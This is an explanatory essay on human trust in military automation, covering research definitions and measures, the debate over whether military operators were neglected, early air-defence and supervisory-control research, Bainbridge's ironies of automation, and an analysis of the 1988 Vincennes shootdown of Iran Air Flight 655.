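# Trust in Military Automation: The Claim That Military Operators Were Neglected, and the Research Done on Them

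## What is claimed about the neglect of military operators

Trust in automation is a subject within human factors (also called ergonomics), the study of how people work with machines. Researchers ask when people rely on a machine to sense, analyze, decide or act in a person's place, and whether that reliance is wise. Armed forces have long had a stake in the answer. They used electromechanical fire-control computers in the Second World War, and several now field software that proposes targets. Yet some researchers complain that their field has left out the people who operate military systems, while others say military work has had more than its share of attention. The two groups often mean different things by "neglect", and sometimes by "trust".

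### A label on a screen

"Operator" here means the service member who runs or supervises a system, as distinct from its designer, its commander or a student who plays the part in a laboratory. An operator at an air-defence battery might see a fast-approaching radar track that the software labels a missile but that is actually an aircraft from her own side. She has perhaps half a minute to decide whether to fire. If she does, she commits fratricide, a mistaken attack on friendly forces.

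Her trust is her attitude to the software. John Lee and Katrina See (2004) defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one is vulnerable. This is the usual definition, and *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) adopts it. Both conditions hold at the battery, since she cannot verify the label in time and a mistake in either direction may kill people.

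Some scholars object to using the word "trust" for machines, because trust between people involves a belief in the other's goodwill as well as competence, and a machine has no motives. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, acknowledge the objection but use the word in a narrower sense, to mean positive expectations of how the machine will behave, whatever one thinks about intentions.

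Reliance is behavior, so if the operator fires because of the software's label, she has relied on it. Trust and reliance usually occur together, but she may doubt the software and still act on the label because she has eight other tracks to watch, or trust it and check anyway because her orders require it.

Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the system can do, and it is hard to achieve. Suppose the software mislabels one in every thousand friendly aircraft as a missile and never misses a real missile. Over a period with 2,000 friendly flights and one missile, it will produce about two false missile labels and one true one. An operator who fires on every missile label will shoot at about two friendly aircraft and one missile, even though the software is right 99.9 per cent of the time. To judge how far to trust a label, she needs some idea of how many friendly aircraft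 and missiles to expect, as well as the software's accuracy.

When calibration fails, people either rely on automation when they should not, which is called misuse, or fail to rely on it when they should, which is called disuse. Two newer terms, automation bias and algorithm aversion, describe how people handle advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin 2026) divides automation bias into two forms. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when the operator fires on the false label. An error of omission is missing something because the system gave no alert, as when she overlooks a real missile that the system did not label. Algorithm aversion is rejecting algorithmic advice that one would do better to follow, as when an operator holds fire against a real missile because she distrusts the computer that identified it.

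Kahn and colleagues point out that strong automation bias rules out algorithm aversion, but an operator without the bias is not necessarily averse and may just be using the system as intended, so the two are not simply opposite ends of one scale. They also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reports that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Making software more accurate can therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

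Automation can do more than supply a label. Researchers grade it by level, from the person doing everything to the machine acting without the person, and by stage: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The missile label belongs to analysis. A prompt to engage belongs to decision selection, and software that ranks or proposes options in this way but leaves the choice to a person is a decision support system. In a battery that fires by itself, the last stage is automated too, and the operator who watches it and occasionally steps in is exercising supervisory control. The boundary between analysis and decision selection matters most. According to research reviewed in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?* (Pak, Rovira and colleagues, 2017), unreliable automation does more damage in the stages after analysis, because operators who have over-trusted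 the machine lack the time and information to recover.

### Measuring trust

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they infer it, most often by asking participants to rate statements about a system on a numbered scale before or after using it. One popular questionnaire is the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, from 2000. Researchers can instead infer trust from behaviour. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) lists the behaviours that suit aviation, which are whether participants follow the system's recommendations, hand it tasks they could do manually, override it, or leave it alone even when it errs, and how long they take to respond to an alert. Some laboratories also record brain activity or facial expression. Ranes and colleagues left physiological measures out of their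 own study, reasoning that the suitable ones track arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust.

Questionnaires and behaviour can disagree because they measure different stages of a process. Kohn and colleagues explain this with a 1995 model of trust in organisations by Roger Mayer and co-workers. In the model, a person first judges how trustworthy the other party is, influenced by a general propensity to trust. That judgement leads to trust itself, which is a willingness to take a risk. Whether the person then takes the risk also depends on how large it seems, and the outcome affects the next judgement. Questionnaires measure the judgement, the propensity and the willingness, while behavioural measures record the final act, which the situation also influences. Trust can also shift within a single session, and a questionnaire filled in afterwards reduces the whole session to one number.

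An operator at the battery might therefore rate their trust in the software three out of seven on a form and still fire on its label. Ranes and colleagues found something similar when they had 17 active-duty military aviators perform a set of simulated flight tasks, four of which could be automated. Aviators with a higher general propensity to trust technology reported more trust in this system, but neither measure of trust predicted how much they used it. Their workload did predict whether they followed its prompts, and the kind of task predicted when they handed work over unprompted. With 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest link between trust and use, and laboratory studies have often found one. Still, the result suggests that a survey in which officers say they distrust an algorithm is weak evidence of what they would do with half a minute to decide.

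*Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings* (2024) notes that the options for measuring trust have multiplied over a decade, with little consideration of how well they work in operational environments. Kohn and colleagues write that newcomers to the field tend to invent their own unvalidated questionnaires, so two studies of military trust may measure different things under the same name.

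### Four versions of the claim

"Military operators were neglected" can mean at least four things:

- Researchers have done few studies of military automation of any kind.
- They have done the studies, but seldom with serving operators as the subjects.
- They have studied operators, but the results stayed out of open publication or never reached the people who design equipment.
- They have studied pilots and cockpits at length, and command and control very little.

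Command and control (C2) is the people, procedures and systems commanders use to direct forces, including deciding what to engage. The operator at the battery works within this structure.

Any of these versions of the claim can be true while another is false. A hundred experiments on military target recognition that used only undergraduates would show that studies exist but that operators were left out of them. An army that tested its own missile crews every year and kept the reports secret would not have neglected its operators, though they would be absent from every journal. Research on fighter pilots, however extensive, is not evidence about operators in a command post. People who quote or dismiss the claim do not always say which version they mean, and evidence against one does not refute the others.

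The most recent claim that few studies exist comes from Kahn and colleagues, who wrote in May 2026 that there is "limited behavioral research on automation bias in military contexts" and that both automation bias and algorithm aversion remain insufficiently tested for AI-based military decision support. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) tried to measure something similar in *Trusted Partners*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, by searching the US military's research budget documents for fiscal year 2020. The word "trust" appeared in 18 of the 789 research components related to autonomy (2 per cent) and 11 of the 287 related to AI (4 per cent). This is a count of words in budget descriptions, and the researchers say that many other descriptions used related but distinct terms, such as reliability or explainability.

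The count of experiments in Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review is evidence against this claim. The review gathered 127 studies of trust in automation from 2002 to mid-2013, and Pak and colleagues reproduce its breakdown by type of system. The largest group, 31 studies, tested aids for combat identification, which means telling friendly, hostile and neutral targets apart before firing. Pak and colleagues say that nearly 80 per cent of the studies fell in military, security or industrial domains, meaning the four largest categories, but in their own table those categories come to 91 studies, or 72 per cent. The other three are general decision aids (25 studies), monitoring tasks and faults (24), and detectors for weapons in luggage (11). Only the combat identification studies, 24 per cent of the total, are military by name.

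Field (2019), in *Trust in Automation*, a paper for an undersea defence conference, repeats the higher figure as approximately 80 per cent in "high criticality domains such as military/security". The paper opens by saying that highly specialised and critical domains are the most researched in the field. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, writing from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, calls the literature on trust and automation "expansive", though he is describing the literature as a whole, not its military part.

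These statements conflict less than they seem to. The 127 studies predate the machine-learning systems that worry Kahn and colleagues, and Konaev and colleagues likewise describe a rich literature on automation but far less research on autonomous systems and AI. A reader could accept both and conclude that the shortage is of research on the newest equipment. Whether the older work can fill the gap depends on how well its findings transfer, and opinions on that differ. Researchers on human-autonomy teaming, in which people and autonomous systems work as partners, have argued that military settings involve lethal force, time pressure and questions of responsibility that civilian applications have not addressed. Pak and colleagues found that trust varied with the domain of the technology even among ordinary consumer devices, which gives some reason for caution about applying results from other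 domains.

**Few serving operators.** Pak and colleagues, whose paper reports much military research, also make the clearest complaint about its subjects. They observe that studies meant to apply to soldiers often used college students for convenience. In a typical example, Pearson (2016) asked 126 undergraduates from an introductory political science course to choose a safe route for a military convoy. These students were stand-ins for serving operators. Cadets are a less obvious case of the same substitution. The military group in Pak and colleagues' own experiment consisted of 53 cadets with an average age of 19.5, who judged short stories about devices such as pacemakers and weather radios. Kahn and colleagues also tested cadets, at West Point, as a proxy for officers. Both groups of cadets would count as military participants but not as operators.

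The neglect of military operators is said to matter because armed forces have their own culture, which Pak and colleagues describe as one of hierarchy, discipline and deference to rules. They cite an earlier suggestion by Kennedy, Sibley and Coyne that soldiers may treat a machine as a teammate and so expect too much of it. Studies of students cannot reveal such an effect if it exists. When Pak and colleagues wrote, though, no study had shown that military culture changes trust in automation, so this objection to student samples rested on a conjecture.

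Field's paper offers evidence both for and against the claim of neglect. Field calls critical domains the most researched, but says in the next sentence that few studies have explored organisational culture. She interviewed 20 members of the British forces, nine of them submariners, with between 7 and 36 years of service. Some said that military training prepares people to trust new systems, through the responsibility that runs down a chain of command, while others said that bad experiences and a sense of lost autonomy reduce trust. Her interviews and the tests of aviators by Ranes and colleagues show that some research on military operators does exist. Konaev and colleagues raise a related worry, that most research on trust between people and machines takes place under closely controlled laboratory conditions. Recruiting more serving personnel would not by itself solve that problem.

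The third version of the claim is that the research was done but is hard to find. Much defence research appears as grey literature (technical reports, theses and conference papers outside the journals). The aviator study is a report from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, cleared for unlimited public release. Field's paper is marked "BAE Systems proprietary", although anyone can read it online. Reports under tighter restrictions would not turn up in a search of journals. This makes the claim hard to test from outside, because a reviewer who finds nothing cannot tell whether the research was never done or just not released.

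A published finding may also leave equipment unchanged. Konaev and colleagues describe a preference in US defence research for "building trust into the system", in which engineers specify features such as reliability and explainability at the outset and then test for them. They think this is necessary but not enough without research on the people who will use the system, because the trust one team has learned to place in a machine may not carry over to the next team. Their complaint is about where research effort goes. It is not evidence that designers ignored findings they had about operators, a stronger charge that would need support from the history of a particular system.

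Balis and O'Neill wrote in 2022 that AI's potentially profound impact on military decision-making and command and control had "attracted little attention outside specialist groups", compared with the public attention given to the technology itself. They drew on existing literature and on interviews with experts and users, not on a count of studies. Their wording allows that specialists may have been studying the subject actively.

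Specialists did study military operators. *The Ergonomics of Command and Control*, Stanton and Baber's introduction to a 2006 special issue of the journal *Ergonomics*, says that the discipline has paid special attention to human control of systems since it began, just after the Second World War. Stanton and Baber treat command and control as a broad category that includes ambulance dispatch, rail networks and nuclear power as well as armies, and they think the problems in these places share interesting similarities. Seven of the fifteen papers they introduce are military. One team studied planning tools for land battles, and another studied terrain displays that a tank commander might use. Others examined talk between fighter pilots and their controllers, the workload of crews in warship command rooms, and cases from the Gulf War.

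That is hard to reconcile with a blanket claim that nobody studied command and control. But the editors mention trust only in a list of things that matter to human supervisors, alongside workload, situation awareness (knowing what is going on around one) and error. They summarise the seven military papers as being about planning, displays, communication, workload and situation awareness. The paper closest to the case of the operator with the false label is about how people detect and recover from automation failures, and its authors interviewed air traffic staff.

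## 1940s to mid-1990s: Military origins and a theory of trust built on civilian work

Human factors research began with military operators as its subjects. In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, of the US Army Air Forces' Aero Medical Laboratory, published an analysis of 460 accounts of errors that pilots had made with cockpit controls. Pilots had often moved the wrong control, such as the landing-gear lever instead of the flap lever. Fitts and Jones put much of the blame on cockpit design. This military-funded research was not about trust, because the pilots were working the controls by hand and had no machine's judgement to accept or reject.

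Fitts is also known for the Fitts list, which appeared in a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control. It sets out what people do better than machines, such as recognising patterns and improvising, and what machines do better, such as responding fast and repeating a task without variation. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory primer on automated air defence, credit Fitts with the first formal treatment of how to divide work between people and machines. His principle was to give each the tasks it does best. He also suggested that machines should monitor people, but most later automated systems required people to monitor machines.

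The principle worked while machines were fairly limited. By 1963 a critic named Jordan was arguing that people and machines should share tasks, because comparing them item by item treats a person as a kind of machine. Hawley and colleagues think his idea had little immediate effect. They describe the next influential view, which they credit to Alphonse Chapanis in 1970, as "let the machine do it." Under this view, designers automate whatever they can, because it is cheaper to improve a machine's reliability than a person's. People are left with the tasks that are too hard or too expensive to automate, and those tasks may not form a job that anyone can understand or stay alert doing.

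### Computers in air defence

Air-defence crews were among the first operators to work under this arrangement. Hawley and colleagues write that in the era of guns, a crew found aircraft by eye and ear and fired at whatever threatened it, with little coordination between units. Long-range bombers changed that in the mid-1950s. Missiles were too expensive to fire in a barrage, so commanders had to pick the best-placed unit to fire one or two at each bomber. They also had to coordinate the missiles with their own fighters, which might be chasing the same target, and avoid shooting those fighters down.

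The AN/TSQ-51 Missile Mentor was one of the US Army's early computerised command systems for air defence. It stored information about the battle and passed commands, status reports and intelligence over data links. Its successor, the AN/TSQ-73 Missile Minder, could also recommend which unit should engage which threat, and operators could let it generate the commands for an air battle automatically. Both systems were separate from the weapons they directed. Patriot, which the Army fielded in the early 1980s, put decision-making logic into the weapon system itself so that a battery could engage more threats, faster. In both Gulf wars, crews monitored Patriot as it engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode, though in 2003 Patriot units also fired on friendly aircraft.

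Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), devised the best-known scale for grading such systems. Hawley and colleagues reproduce a 1992 version but do not place the Army's systems on it, so the right-hand column below is inferred from their descriptions of those systems.

| Level | What the computer does | Air-defence example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Gun crews; Missile Mentor, as regards choosing a target |
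| 2 | Lists all the possible actions | |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | |
| 4 | Suggests one action | Missile Minder making recommendations |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | |
| 6 | Gives the operator limited time to veto, then acts | Patriot in automatic mode, if there is time to veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the operator | Patriot in automatic mode, if there is not |
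| 8 | Acts, and tells the operator only if asked | |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to tell the operator | |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the operator | |

Missile Minder would move to between levels 5 and 7 when its operators let it generate commands, depending on how much they could still intervene. Missile Mentor fits the scale badly because the scale grades only choosing and acting. Missile Mentor took over a great deal of work in gathering and passing on information, yet it shares level 1 with a gun crew. Grading automation by stage as well as by level avoids this problem.

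Patriot's level of automation depends on how much time the operator has to respond as well as on the software. A system that gives its operator two seconds to veto an action is nominally at level 6 but in practice close to level 7. Patriot's operators could also change the level during a battle. Hawley and colleagues describe a switch from semi-automatic to automatic mode as "trading control", in which the computer takes over activities from the operator, who can take them back.

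### The Navy's part in the theory

Researchers usually trace the ten levels to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. The US Navy paid for the report. Its contract number also appears on another MIT report, *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* (Moray, 1980), which lists the Office of Naval Research as its controlling office. Engineers at the Naval Ocean Systems Center also credited that office with sponsoring Sheridan's research on supervisory control, in a report on an undersea manipulator that the Naval Undersea Museum put online in 2026. The same Navy programme paid Perceptronics, a Californian company, for the work on supervisory control reported in *Man-Machine Communication in Remote Manipulation* (Chu, Crooks and Freedy, 1980).

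Military funding therefore helped to produce one of the field's basic tools. It may also have helped to develop the idea of trust, since Jieun Lee's doctoral thesis at the University of Tsukuba, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), lists the 1978 report among the works in which Sheridan suggested that operators' trust matters to supervisory control. But the Navy had asked about machines that search the seabed and pick things up, and Sheridan's interest in supervisory control had begun with spacecraft, which are even less like a command post. A signal to a distant spacecraft can take minutes or hours, so ground controllers cannot steer it moment by moment, and he proposed giving some of the control to computers on board.

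Neville Moray's report for the Navy introduced the psychology that designers of supervised systems would need. He found "very little direct research on supervisory control" and had to extrapolate from ordinary laboratory studies. He had in mind process control, power stations, aircraft cockpits and remotely controlled underwater vehicles. He gave air traffic control its own section but did not give one to combat, although the Navy sponsored the report.

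### Bainbridge's ironies

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 drew attention to civilian control rooms, and research on them produced the most influential account of how automation affects operators. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied the process industries, in which operators control continuous flows of material through a plant. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its human operator.

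She argues that designers who regard operators as unreliable try to remove them but cannot automate everything, so operators are left to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator makes a few well-timed adjustments and the plant settles smoothly at its new level, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching a screen, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one again. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual when they are out of practice.

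The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to step in lacks that feel and must make decisions with very little information.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited research by Norman Mackworth, who had begun studying vigilance during the war because of the problems of British radar operators. It showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can reduce the need for constant attention, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

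Automation is hardest to monitor when the computer makes decisions. It can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so an operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. She can only judge whether its answer seems acceptable. If the designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, she has no clear basis for judging the answer. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The air-defence operator whose screen labels an object as a missile faces the same problem.

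Bainbridge discussed trust only briefly. She warned against adding artificial computer failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system. She also knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched it to manual. Later researchers would call this disuse, but Bainbridge connected it to skill and status. In her account, operators want to know that they could run the plant if they had to, and monitoring is boring but carries responsibility.

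Some of her remedies would be hard for an army to adopt. She recommended automatic shut-down where shutting down is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds she wanted a reliable automatic response, and if engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. A chemical company can follow that advice, but shutting down a battery during an attack, or deciding not to build one, leaves the people it was meant to protect undefended.

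### Trust in a milk pump

Bonnie Muir made trust testable in a control room. Jieun Lee's thesis explains how Muir adapted two theories of trust between people. Bernard Barber's theory distinguishes three expectations: that the natural and moral order will persist, that others are competent, and that they will meet their responsibilities to us. The other theory, by John Rempel and colleagues, describes how trust in close relationships grows from predictability (the partner acts consistently) to dependability (the partner seems a reliable person) to faith that the partner can be relied on in new situations. Muir expected trust in machines to develop in the same order.

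In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) tested Muir's theory of trust in two experiments with a computer simulation of a milk pasteurisation plant. Jieun Lee, who later rebuilt the simulation, describes how it worked. Raw milk flowed from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk that came out at between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counted as pasteurised. Hotter milk was burnt and went to waste, and cooler milk went back to the vat to be heated again. Participants tried to produce as much pasteurised milk as possible. They set the heating themselves, but could either type in targets for the pump or leave it on automatic.

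The "operators" in these papers had learned to run the plant in the laboratory, and Lee treats the theory as one about untrained individuals. The experimenters gave them pumps of different quality, which could make errors in controlling the flow or in displaying it. Some errors were constant, so participants could learn to expect them, while others varied. After each session, participants rated their trust in the pump and the qualities that might explain that trust.

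Participants' trust rested mainly on how competent the pump seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced it, even an error that did not affect the plant's output. Distrust of one function of the pump spread to its other function but not to independent equipment in the same plant. Participants used the automation when they trusted it and ran the plant by hand when they distrusted it. They also checked trusted automation less. Trust can therefore harm an operator who never consciously decides to rely on the machine, because she checks it less often and has fewer chances to catch its mistakes.

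Trust did not develop in the order Muir had predicted. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at first, followed by dependability and then predictability. Many later papers built on this result, but it has not held up well. Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 male students at Tsukuba and found that dependability was generally the best predictor throughout. Lee, Yamani and colleagues also reported in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) that faith was not the best predictor. FORRT, a project that catalogues attempts to repeat published studies, records their study as a failed replication. Lee suggests that people's experience of automation has changed since the 1980s, and culture may also have played a part. Either ordering could also be partly due to chance, because there were so few participants. These results concern how trust develops and do not refute the link between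 trust and use, for which there was separate evidence.

That evidence came from another series of experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, by John Lee and his doctoral supervisor, Moray. Lee later co-wrote the usual definition of trust. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four of the experiments. The plant now had three automatic controllers, and participants could take over from any of them.

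In the first experiment he introduced both transient and continuous faults, and their effect on trust lasted for several trials. According to Jieun Lee's summary of the published results, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared. It partly recovered while the fault continued, as people got used to it, but did not return to its earlier level.

The second experiment examined when people hand control to the machine. Trust alone did not explain their choices, because participants also considered how well they could do the job themselves. This finding is the source of the well-known rule that people tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence. The rule predicts that someone who rates her trust at 7 out of 10 and her own ability at 5 will use the automatic controller, and that she will take over if a fault lowers her trust to 3.

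John Lee's full model was less abrupt, because it took account of habit and of each person's general bias for or against automation. A simplified version, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how it works:

*use now = 0.5 × previous use + 10 × (trust − self-confidence) + 25*

Use is the percentage of time on automatic, and the final 25 stands for this person's bias. With trust at 7 and self-confidence at 5, her use settles at 90 per cent. When the fault lowers her trust to 3, use falls to 50 per cent in the next trial, then to 30 and 20, approaching 10. If years of watching have also worn away her skill, as Bainbridge feared, and her self-confidence is only 3, the same fault lowers use to 70 per cent, then 60 and 55, and it settles at 50. She distrusts the machine just as much, but she leaves it on automatic half the time because she does not think she would do better.

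The full model, which included biases as well as trust and self-confidence, accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much participants used the three controllers. That is a close fit for behavioural research, but trust and self-confidence would explain less by themselves. In the third experiment, the model still worked with different faults, and participants' biases matched their general attitudes to automation. In the fourth, participants checked automation more often when they distrusted it, which agrees with Muir and Moray. People seem to compare their trust in automation with their self-confidence, so a questionnaire about trust alone measures only one side of that comparison.

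### What civil aviation added

Unlike the dairy simulations, research on airline pilots provided evidence from people who worked with automation for a living. By 1980, researchers studying flight-deck automation were drawing on accident reports, incidents reported to a NASA database, and interviews with crews and airline managers. They worried about whether pilots would notice failures and be able to take over by hand, and about how automation was affecting pilots' skills and job satisfaction.

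Hawley and colleagues took several lessons for air defence from this work. Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry argued in 1980 that users trust a system less if they don't understand how it works, and that designers should make automation do a task in roughly the way its user would. They wanted pilots to learn manual operation before automated operation, so that pilots would have some basis for judging the machine. They also thought automation should be optional. A 1983 survey of users by Deborah Boehm-Davis and colleagues found that automated systems rarely performed as well as first promised, and that training could become more demanding because people had to learn two ways of operating and got little practice at one of them.

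An airline pilot is more like a military operator than a student running a simulated dairy is. Pilots are highly trained, work in crews and could die if they make a mistake. But they also fly often, and they learn something from each flight about how the automation behaves. Missile crews get plenty of practice in simulators but may never see a real attack, so they have much less chance to learn how far to trust the system during one.

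### From the dairy to the battery

Whether these findings apply to military operators depends partly on what kind of work air defence is. Hawley and colleagues call it a form of process control. Operators read displays, make decisions, change settings and then see the results on the displays, much as they would in a chemical plant. On this view, the civilian research applies directly. Some of it surely does, because people lose unused skills and stop paying attention to uneventful screens whatever the machine controls.

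In an industrial process, however, many minutes or hours may pass before most of the effect of a control action appears, according to the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983). The operator of such a process can often try something and see whether it works. The operator at the battery has only half a minute, and a missile she launches at a friendly aircraft may hit it before she learns of the mistake.

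Operating a milk pump also involves no opponent who tries to deceive the operator. In his report for the Navy, Moray listed eight properties of the world in which operators work, including that it is complex, noisy and somewhat predictable from its present state, but he did not list the presence of an opponent. An enemy pilot may fly like a friendly one or jam the radar, and will do so where the system is weakest. A system that has been right a thousand times in exercises may therefore fail on the first day of a war, and an operator whose trust perfectly matched its record would be wrong to keep trusting it.

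Mistakes in the dairy also had only minor consequences. Milk that was too cool was recirculated, and burnt milk lowered the output. Moray quoted the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen on this difference between laboratory and real tasks: "Risk is incurred in ways which can never be simulated in the laboratory." We cannot tell from the pasteurisation experiments whether lethal risk would make an operator check more carefully or defer to the machine to avoid carrying the decision alone.

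The rule about trust and self-confidence is harder to apply to operators who take orders. Participants in the simulations chose between manual and automatic control, and Hawley and colleagues specify that trust determines use if operators have a choice. A commander can order a crew to use automatic mode. The crew's trust would then affect how closely they watch the system and how readily they question it, but not whether they use it. Even operators who are free to choose may have no practical alternative to the computer when the target is a ballistic missile. Nobody can plot an interception by hand in the time available, so an operator's confidence in doing without the computer should be close to zero, and the rule predicts that she will use it even if she hardly trusts it.

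Military researchers knew that relying on civilian studies left a gap. Some twenty years after the Army fielded Patriot, Hawley and colleagues were writing for the people who command air-defence units and design their systems, but they still relied heavily on studies of industrial plants, airliners and the simulated dairy. They wrote that in many settings, including air-defence command and control, "we do not have a good understanding" of what the supervisor's job consists of, how to support it or how to train people for it.

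## 1988 to 2007: The Vincennes shootdown and the computerised command post

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a radar and computer system that tracks many aircraft at once and displays them to the crew who decide what to engage. The crew were serving military operators in combat, so the case tests ideas that researchers had developed with volunteers running a simulated dairy.

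Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, and the US Department of Defense published his findings as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The report draws on the ship's data tapes as well as testimony, so readers can compare what the equipment recorded with what the crew reported. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, each added comments, and they disagreed about which mistakes had mattered.

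### Seven minutes

Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. One of the ship's guns had fouled, and a hard turn at 30 knots made the ship heel sharply. An Iranian patrol aircraft about 60 nautical miles away was well placed to guide an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of something unusual over the Fourth of July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. The airliner left 27 minutes behind any scheduled departure, headed towards the ship and did not answer repeated radio warnings. The decision to fire came seven minutes and five seconds after the ship first detected the airliner, and only about four minutes after Captain Will Rogers learned of a possible air threat.

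The crew labelled the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy" from the start, because internal directives required that label for every track from Iran, a rule that Crist, in his comments to the US Department of Defense, promised to correct. The identification supervisor then made the label more specific. His job included querying aircraft transponders, which reply with a coded signal. Military aircraft use Mode II replies, while civil and military aircraft both use Mode III. The airliner was sending only Mode III, but the supervisor's console registered a Mode II reply with code 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

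That reply probably came from somewhere else. The supervisor had set his console to query the area around Bandar Abbas, and the setting did not follow the aircraft he had selected unless he moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and the crew entered the track into the system as one, which in Crist's view made it a "positive, authoritative identification". One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label. The ship's main radar system held only the Mode III code throughout.

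The altitude error came later and is harder to explain. Rogers received correct ranges and altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. The tactical information coordinator, who passed track data to the rest of the team, then began reporting that it was descending at 1,000 feet per mile. His own console would have shown it climbing steadily. Three others on watch also believed it was descending, though they may not have reached that conclusion independently. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire.

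| | What the equipment recorded | What Rogers heard |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III throughout, plus one or two stray Mode II replies on a separate console | A code that Iranian military aircraft used |
| Altitude | Climbing, above 13,000 feet when he fired | Descending rapidly |
| Route | Inside a corridor 20 miles wide, 3 or 4 miles off its centre line | Veering off its route into an attack profile |
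| Aircraft type | Nothing | F-14 |

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist examined the differences between the tapes and the testimony. They suggested that the causes were fatigue, stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening misperceive whatever does not fit their expectations. Crist found this the most reasonable explanation. It is plausible, but the two specialists reached Bahrain only after the hearing had closed, and nobody could test their idea by comparing the crew with one that had no such expectations.

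### Whom the crew trusted

Kahn and colleagues use the shootdown as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do, but their account conflicts with the official record. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output, citing an earlier 2024 publication on which Kahn was also the lead author. Aegis made no such identification, so the crew had none to reject. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", a judgement the Navy left to people. He also wrote that the sensors had given no clear information that the aircraft was not an F-14.

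A weaker version of the claim is true. The equipment held accurate data suggesting that the aircraft was not attacking, above all that it was climbing, and the crew did not use it. But nobody on Vincennes appears to have read the correct altitude and disbelieved it, as algorithm aversion would require. Rogers even delayed firing because of his sensor data. He had permission to fire at 20 miles, and his air-warfare adviser urged him to do so, but the ship had detected no electronic emissions that would confirm the aircraft was a fighter.

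The opposite diagnosis, too much trust in the machine, fits one step. The identification supervisor accepted a reading without establishing which aircraft it came from, which resembles an error of commission. But the console had registered a real signal, and the supervisor attributed it to the wrong aircraft. Once "F-14" was in the system, anyone who read it there was relying on a crew member's conclusion displayed by the computer.

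Most of the misplaced trust was in people. The air-warfare adviser did not check the readout on the console directly in front of him before passing the reports of a descent to Rogers. The adviser later told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and thought reliable. Rogers did not normally use his own readout, because he considered his operators better trained to read it. Crowe defended this, arguing that a captain in combat cannot recheck every figure and has to rely on his subordinates.

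The displays made checking harder than necessary. The captain and his senior officers got much of their information from four large screens, each 42 inches square, which could not show altitude in real time. To see whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to look away to a smaller readout and compare successive numbers. Crowe recommended that the designers consider ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens and do further human engineering on the displays. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* that Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense, promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

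So the shootdown is better evidence of a display problem, and of too much trust among colleagues, than of either too much or too little trust in Aegis. It is less clear that better displays would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that any single correction would have changed the outcome. He reasoned that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been classed as assumed hostile and would still have been approaching the ship without answering.

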